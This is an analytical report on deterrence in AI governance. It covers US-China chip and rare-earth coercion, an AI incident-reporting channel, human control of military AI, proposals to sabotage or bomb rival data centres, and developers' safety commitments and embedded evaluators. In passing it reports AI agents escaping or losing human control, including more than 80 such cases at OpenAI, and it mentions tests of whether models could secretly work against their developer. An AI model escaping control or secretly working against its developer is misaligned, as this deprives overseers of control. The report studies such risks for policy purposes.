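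| Date | Measure or threat | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | China requires export licences for seven rare earths, two days after new American tariffs | Some foreign carmakers ran short of magnets; the rules stayed |
| Mid-April 2025 | The United States requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier limits | Washington agreed in July to allow sales again |
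| Late May 2025 | The United States restricts exports of chip-design software, complaining that China is withholding rare earths | Washington lifted the restrictions in July, after a deal in London on rare earths |
| 29 September 2025 | The United States extends its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Suspended for a year from 10 November |
| 9 October 2025 | China adds five rare earths and claims control over some goods made abroad | Suspended on 7 November, until 10 November 2026 |
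| 10 October 2025 | Donald Trump threatens an extra 100 per cent tariff from 1 November | Never imposed |

Both sides used compellence in the October exchange. China's new rules applied to foreign goods with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value, and Trump responded with a threat that would take effect on a set date. Officials worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the suspensions when they met in South Korea on 30 October. A planned meeting between leaders served as the deadline, as it had for the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. Each side also gave up a measure only weeks old, which is much easier than abandoning a programme built over years.

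Neither government made demands about AI safety, such as testing models, limiting training runs or reporting accidents. China's October rules singled out buyers who made advanced chips or AI with military uses, but their purpose was to control supplies. The episode still matters for enforcing AI limits with trade sanctions, because a rival can retaliate in whatever market it dominates. A government that cut off chips to punish a dangerous project would have to expect retaliation, such as a cutoff of the magnets its car factories need.

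The United States has also weakened the link between chip sales and China's conduct. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. China cannot learn from these terms which behaviour would lead the United States to cut off the supply.

The suspensions were due to end on 10 November 2026, but before then the two governments extended the truce by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 16 November the Commerce Department nevertheless tightened the chip controls, including for data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The new rule may have been a response to an ongoing American scandal over suspected chip smuggling rather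 than to the talks. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that keeping the truce does not protect China from new controls, which would make threats of further controls less effective.

Both countries are meanwhile making themselves harder to threaten. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. This kind of build-up responds to threats and gradually weakens them, because a country that can make its own magnets or chips no longer fears losing imports. It is less dangerous than an arms race because mining capacity can't be used to attack a data centre.

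### A channel for accidents

The chip controls had already disrupted talks about AI in 2024. An American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss AI systems that escape human control, but the Chinese side treated this as an academic worry and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". That November, however, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

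American officials said that alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model had helped to revive the talks in May 2026. Both governments seem to have acted because they believed the danger was real, which is closer to a stag hunt than to compellence. China's fear of an American company's model that resembled a cyberweapon could explain its return to the talks, but not why Washington, which had shown little interest until then, returned too. The evidence can't rule out that each government was also worried about the other's lead.

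China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Linking AI to trade gives each side more to bargain with, but a quarrel over tariffs could also stop officials from discussing AI accidents.

At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi formalised the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's government kept "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The next exchange would happen "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Otherwise the wording is nearly the same, and neither quoted passage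 sets a penalty for failing to report an incident.

It is unclear what the November exchange produced. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a speech in which Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had not yet happened and that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Neither The Straits Times nor VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mentions a separate session of the dialogue in its report on the meeting. Officials may have held one privately, counted the leaders'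 conversation as the exchange, or missed the date.

The channel is a form of assurance, meant to let a government whose company has lost control of an AI system explain the accident before the victim retaliates. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views of what it would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in the other country without permission. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

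An unreliable warning channel could mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose each of three steps has an 80 per cent chance of success: a company notices an escape in time, it tells its government, and the government warns the other side. A warning then arrives for only about half of all accidents (0.8³ = 0.51). If accidents and deliberate attacks are equally common and deliberate attackers send no warning, a victim that hears nothing should raise its estimate that the incident was deliberate from 50 to about 67 per cent. The channel would help when it was used, but it would make unreported accidents look more like attacks. Good domestic reporting rules would reduce the number of missed warnings, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from sending a false apology.

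Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thought China was behind in AI but close enough to believe it could catch up. That plausibly explains why the results went no further than a warning channel, since a state that expects to catch up has little wish to agree to a freeze while it is behind.

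### A human in the loop

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition". According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese state news agency's version, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

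This is an AI safety norm, but neither side has threatened a response if the other breaks it, or said how it would detect a violation. "Major" is also undefined. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who favours the idea, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies.

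An American mistake that spring shows that human involvement may not be much of a safeguard. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

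Biddle's headline exaggerates, since boarding a ship need not lead to war, let alone the nuclear war his essay imagines. But the case satisfied the rule Trump and Xi later discussed, which was to keep humans involved, because a person asked for the report and people would have ordered the interception. They did not properly check the machine-generated claim, and the rule does not require anyone to do so.

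The case is also relevant to sabotage of AI projects, although the ship had nothing to do with AI development. An officer checking whether a foreign data centre is training a forbidden AI system will have far too many records to read, and will probably give them to a language model. If the model reports a violation that never happened, the enforcer attacks a party that complied. Intelligence agencies could reduce this danger by requiring a second source that does not depend on the same model. They would have to insist on this even when they feared they were running out of time to respond.

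### Planning to stop China

Deterrence by sabotage has also moved from papers about AI into mainstream American defence policy debate. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes examines what the United States and China would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were imminent or already existed, but takes no position on whether it will arrive. He considers four situations: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it.

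He recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project. He also wants them to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. His other proposals include diplomatic channels with China and a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

Stokes's drastic options apply if the United States has fallen behind. In a passage quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he says a lagging state could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His last option is to destroy data centres with missiles and bombs. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he calls this the most dangerous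 option and the most likely to cause escalation. According to *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report from Dir.bg, he also warns that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. American planners would have to consider whether strikes could start a general war.

Stokes asks officials to study the option of bombing China, though much of the press coverage made this sound like a call to do it. A rival's intelligence service would still be unwise to ignore the study. His optimism about cyberattacks is less convincing. He reasons that states already treat them to some extent as normal conduct short of war, but states are mostly used to spying and limited disruption. The attack he describes would deprive China of what both governments might by then regard as the most important technology in the world.

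Stokes himself gives two reasons for caution. AGI might emerge gradually or out of sight, so the phases could blur together and nobody would know when to intervene. A country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which could be difficult or too expensive. If so, an attacker could start a war to prevent an advantage that might never have appeared.

Stokes's options also differ from MAIM in what they would prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues want every power to fear bidding for dominance. Stokes considers how Washington might stop Beijing from getting AGI first, and loss of control is only one of the five ways he thinks AGI could affect the balance of power. A Chinese laboratory could not protect itself from such a policy by being careful, because the policy would aim to stop it from succeeding. Washington would therefore have no assurance to offer Beijing,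 except perhaps a promise to stop at the same point.

### How China has responded

*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to Stokes in the editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?* It called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also treated the think tank's contingency plan as evidence of American intentions, because people move between CNAS and the US government and an extreme idea in a report could later become policy.

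The editorial warned that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", but did not say how. This is a vague form of deterrence against attacks on data centres, and it would make no difference to how carefully anyone develops AI.

That is a response to an American plan for attacking China, so it is only indirect evidence of how Chinese officials would view MAIM, under which China could also threaten American projects. They might welcome that ability. But a government that suspects American arms control proposals of being traps would have reason to distrust one that required it to leave its data centres exposed.

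Chinese experts do discuss the dangers that MAIM is meant to contain. In a document from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a speaker argues that some AI risks are too large for any one country to handle and that China and the United States share responsibility for reducing them. The speaker names AI-assisted cyberattacks as one of the main concerns. The argument is for cooperation, and it leaves open whether the speaker would want threats to back it.

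### Data centres in a war

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reports that the attacks knocked some American warfighting capabilities offline, but does not specify which ones or for how long.

The strikes support one premise of MAIM, that above-ground data centres are easy to hit, since Iran hit them despite being a much weaker military power than China. However, these were commercial sites close to Iran, and a defended training centre in the middle of the United States would be harder to reach. Iran was also fighting a war rather than trying to enforce restraint, and no developer could tell from an attack on a Gulf cloud provider what it would have to stop doing to be safe.

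Serving civilian customers evidently did little to protect the data centres, and an attack may be more dangerous for everyone if a data centre also serves the military. If the armed forces run their software in the same building where a company trains its models, a rival that cuts the power to stop the training also shuts down that software. The victim could mistake this for the start of a war, even if the attacker carefully explained that it cared only about the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centres away from cities, and the same reasoning would also support keeping military computing out of those data centres.

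The Gulf strikes gave companies and governments a good reason to disperse and protect their data centres, whether or not they have heard of MAIM. The bombing of data centres in that war will also make it harder to win support for an agreement to leave AI projects open to sabotage.

### Arming against a rival's AI

Governments are adding AI to their cyber operations. Kraprayoon and Ee note in *When AI runs the operations* that the cyber strategy Trump released in March 2026 includes a pledge to adopt AI agents for both "network defense and disruption". Four months earlier, Anthropic had assessed that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state were using its Claude model to carry out much of a spying campaign. The US may have been reacting to China, or it may have wanted a cheaper way to do what it was already doing. The order of events fits both explanations equally well, and no reason is given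 in the quoted pledge.

Bessent came closer to naming a rival's programme as the motive. In his November interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. This is an example of the security dilemma, because the leading models that would protect Americans can also be used to attack China. However, he was defending a lead in AI generally and did not announce a new offensive programme.

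The American and Chinese statements about the dialogue, as the press quotes them, contain no open threats of sabotage, but a summit communiqué is an unlikely place to find one. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker warns that the idea of bombing data centres is "taking hold in capitals around the world". The speaker names no government and states no condition for an attack, so this is evidence of worry more than of a deterrent threat.

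Public records are a poor guide to what governments have done in secret. A sabotaged training run may look like a software fault, and a company that discovers the cause may not want to tell its investors. If someone thought there was a 30 per cent chance that some state had already sabotaged a rival's AI project, and a one in five chance that such sabotage would become public, the lack of any public report should lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent. Successful deterrence is also hard to detect. If a government has privately warned a rival and the rival has quietly dropped a project, both have reason to say nothing, and outsiders would not know that the warning had worked.

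## What AI developers have done about each other's safety since 2025

AI developers have only mild ways to put pressure on each other. A company that secretly sabotaged a competitor's AI project would be committing a crime, whereas a government that did the same to a foreign project might never have to answer for it. The closest developers have come to a mutual threat is a set of promises about their own safety practices that depend on how careful their competitors are.

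### What a company can lawfully threaten

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally damage one with malicious code. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates similar offences. The American law exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no exception for a company that thinks its competitor is about to cause a catastrophe. AI companies probably understand each other's projects best, but they cannot legally carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from states.

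Competition law limits what companies can agree to do together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is broadly similar. A company acting alone can usually refuse to do business with a competitor, but if several developers agreed to cut one off, a court might well call it an unlawful boycott, and safety would be a weak defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

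A joint limit on the speed of AI progress could fail for the same reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver. Developers could more easily defend an agreement on how to test models than one on when to release them.

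A company can generally sue a competitor only if the competitor has injured it. Under the Lanham Act, for example, it can sue if it lost sales because of a competitor's false advertising, which might include an invented safety record. It can't sue just because it believes a competitor's training run is dangerous. It can also refuse to sell a competitor access to its models, but this does little harm if the competitor's own models are just as good.

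Publishing a competitor's failures is more promising. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. But both had agreed to this, and the tests did not cover models still in development. A competitor is also a biased examiner, because a rival's bad results may bring it customers.

### Relaxing safeguards if a competitor does

A company can also threaten to relax its own safety requirements. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it later used to classify GPT-6 Astra. The revision said that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised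 to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to changes in the industry, but it could work as a threat. A competitor tempted to skip precautions would know it might not keep its advantage for long. Suppose safeguards cost each of two companies 3 units. If only one company drops them, it also takes 5 units of business from the other. Each company that drops them exposes both to an expected loss of *h* from accidents and public anger.

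| What the two companies do | This company's payoff if *h* = 2 | This company's payoff if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Only this company drops them | 6 | 7 |
| Only the competitor drops them | −7 | −6 |
| Both drop them | −1 | 1 |

If *h* is 2, the threat can work. A company that drops its safeguards gains 6 if its competitor keeps its own, but loses 1 if its competitor follows. The threat to follow is credible, because the competitor loses 1 by following and 7 by keeping its safeguards. But the threat deters only if the competitor is more than 6/7 (about 86 per cent) likely to follow. If *h* is 1, the threat never works, because a company gains by dropping its safeguards even when its competitor does the same. The second case looks closer to reality, since most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the two companies.

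OpenAI's conditions make its clause a weaker threat but also a less dangerous one. "May" implies a probability well below 86 per cent, and a reckless competitor loses little if OpenAI keeps the stronger safeguards anyway. A bigger problem is that any one developer can trigger the clause. If OpenAI has five competitors and each is 80 per cent likely to keep comparable safeguards, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one won't (1 − 0.8⁵). The careful competitors would then face a less careful OpenAI despite having done nothing wrong.

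Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set required safeguards for each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The promise had an exception much like OpenAI's clause. Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower the required safeguards if a competitor reached one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

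Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the pledge. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

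Three commitments that depend on competitors took the pledge's place:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
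- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

None of these commitments includes a punishment. The second offers a reward, because if all competitors can demonstrate their safety, they can expect Anthropic to hold back too. But when Anthropic ended the old pledge, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while the rest carried on, had not yet arisen. A company can't deter carelessness by threatening to weaken its pledge if it has already weakened it because it expects others to be careless.

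The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. This is a reason to expect restraint to break down, but not evidence that it has. Together, the two companies' clauses seem more likely to spread a violation than to prevent one, at least while developers can't see each other's safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. If two companies each need strong evidence that the other is safe before they delay, and neither gets any, neither will delay.

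### Matching a competitor's openness

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed a way to supply that evidence. He had become convinced that developers needed to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and partly because of the Hugging Face breach. As a first step, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In further steps, democratic countries would coordinate with each other and then with authoritarian ones.

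Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require other developers to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that OpenAI would match this precaution by adopting evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

By December, Anthropic had by its own account largely done what it promised with one evaluator, METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR had not commented at that point. In November, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work had begun.

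OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge, and the terms support that argument.

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
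| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Only that run at first; a wider test of monitoring awaits agreement |
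| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of OpenAI's four agreements covers checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which Amodei had put first. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI called METR's assignment less expansive than METR had proposed. Three former OpenAI safety researchers called the agreements a retreat. They had recently lost their jobs at the company, and the magazine's parent company is suing it, so both the researchers and the magazine have reasons to be hostile, but the published terms support their main complaint. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still keep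 the pledge later.

Anthropic's arrangement isn't fully independent either. The company chose its own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations. It can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what the company removed.

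Good evaluators could make the condition (*p* − *q*)*L* > *g* easier to meet, raising *p* by catching companies that broke their promises and lowering *q* by clearing those that kept them. But access alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. During the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face breach, the outside researchers had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident, according to Mother Jones. An evaluator who depends on such analysis could miss a violation or report one that never happened.

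It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI's response. OpenAI said that its agreements supported its commitments under an accord with the White House, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced it to act. Amodei believes that competition for staff helps good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, but his explanation involves no threat.

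### Penalties from outside

Companies can also support laws that would punish a careless competitor. In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles, including outside audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. A competitor might suspect a commercial motive. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

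Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would face a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If it put the chance of the maximum fine at 50 per cent, its expected loss would be €0.75 billion, so it would still gain from releasing a model early to earn an extra €1 billion. The chance would have to exceed two-thirds to deter that release, and even a certain fine would not deter an early release that earned an extra €2 billion.

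Because the maximum fine is never set below €15 million, it is a larger share of turnover for small developers, reaching 15 per cent for a company with annual turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also ask any provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. For a large company, losing European customers could cost more than the fine.

Legal duties still apply when a competitor cheats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the AI Act, while its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond the law. OpenAI could therefore relax its voluntary precautions, but not its legally required ones, in response to a reckless competitor.

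Illinois's audit law, SB 315, requires outside checks. Audits deter mainly by making it more likely that someone will notice a violation. If they raised the chance of the maximum fine in the European example from 50 to 80 per cent, the expected penalty would rise to €1.2 billion, enough to deter the release worth €1 billion.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no penalties. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The executives promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it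 sets up no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply with very different checks. The nearest thing to a threat is a line quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), saying that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

Even so, a company could face legal consequences for breaking a voluntary promise. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he claims, among other things, that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, other public safety pledges could become partly enforceable, perhaps including those in the accord. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it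 out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and no court has ruled.

The fines Bonta wants are small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports fines of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently. California also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Ordering changes could matter a great deal, but taking profits is a weaker deterrent by itself, because a company with an even chance of keeping them still expects to gain.

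The suit could also discourage honesty. OpenAI itself had told the attorney general's office about the more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents. Other developers may conclude that promising and reporting less would reduce what could be used against them in court.
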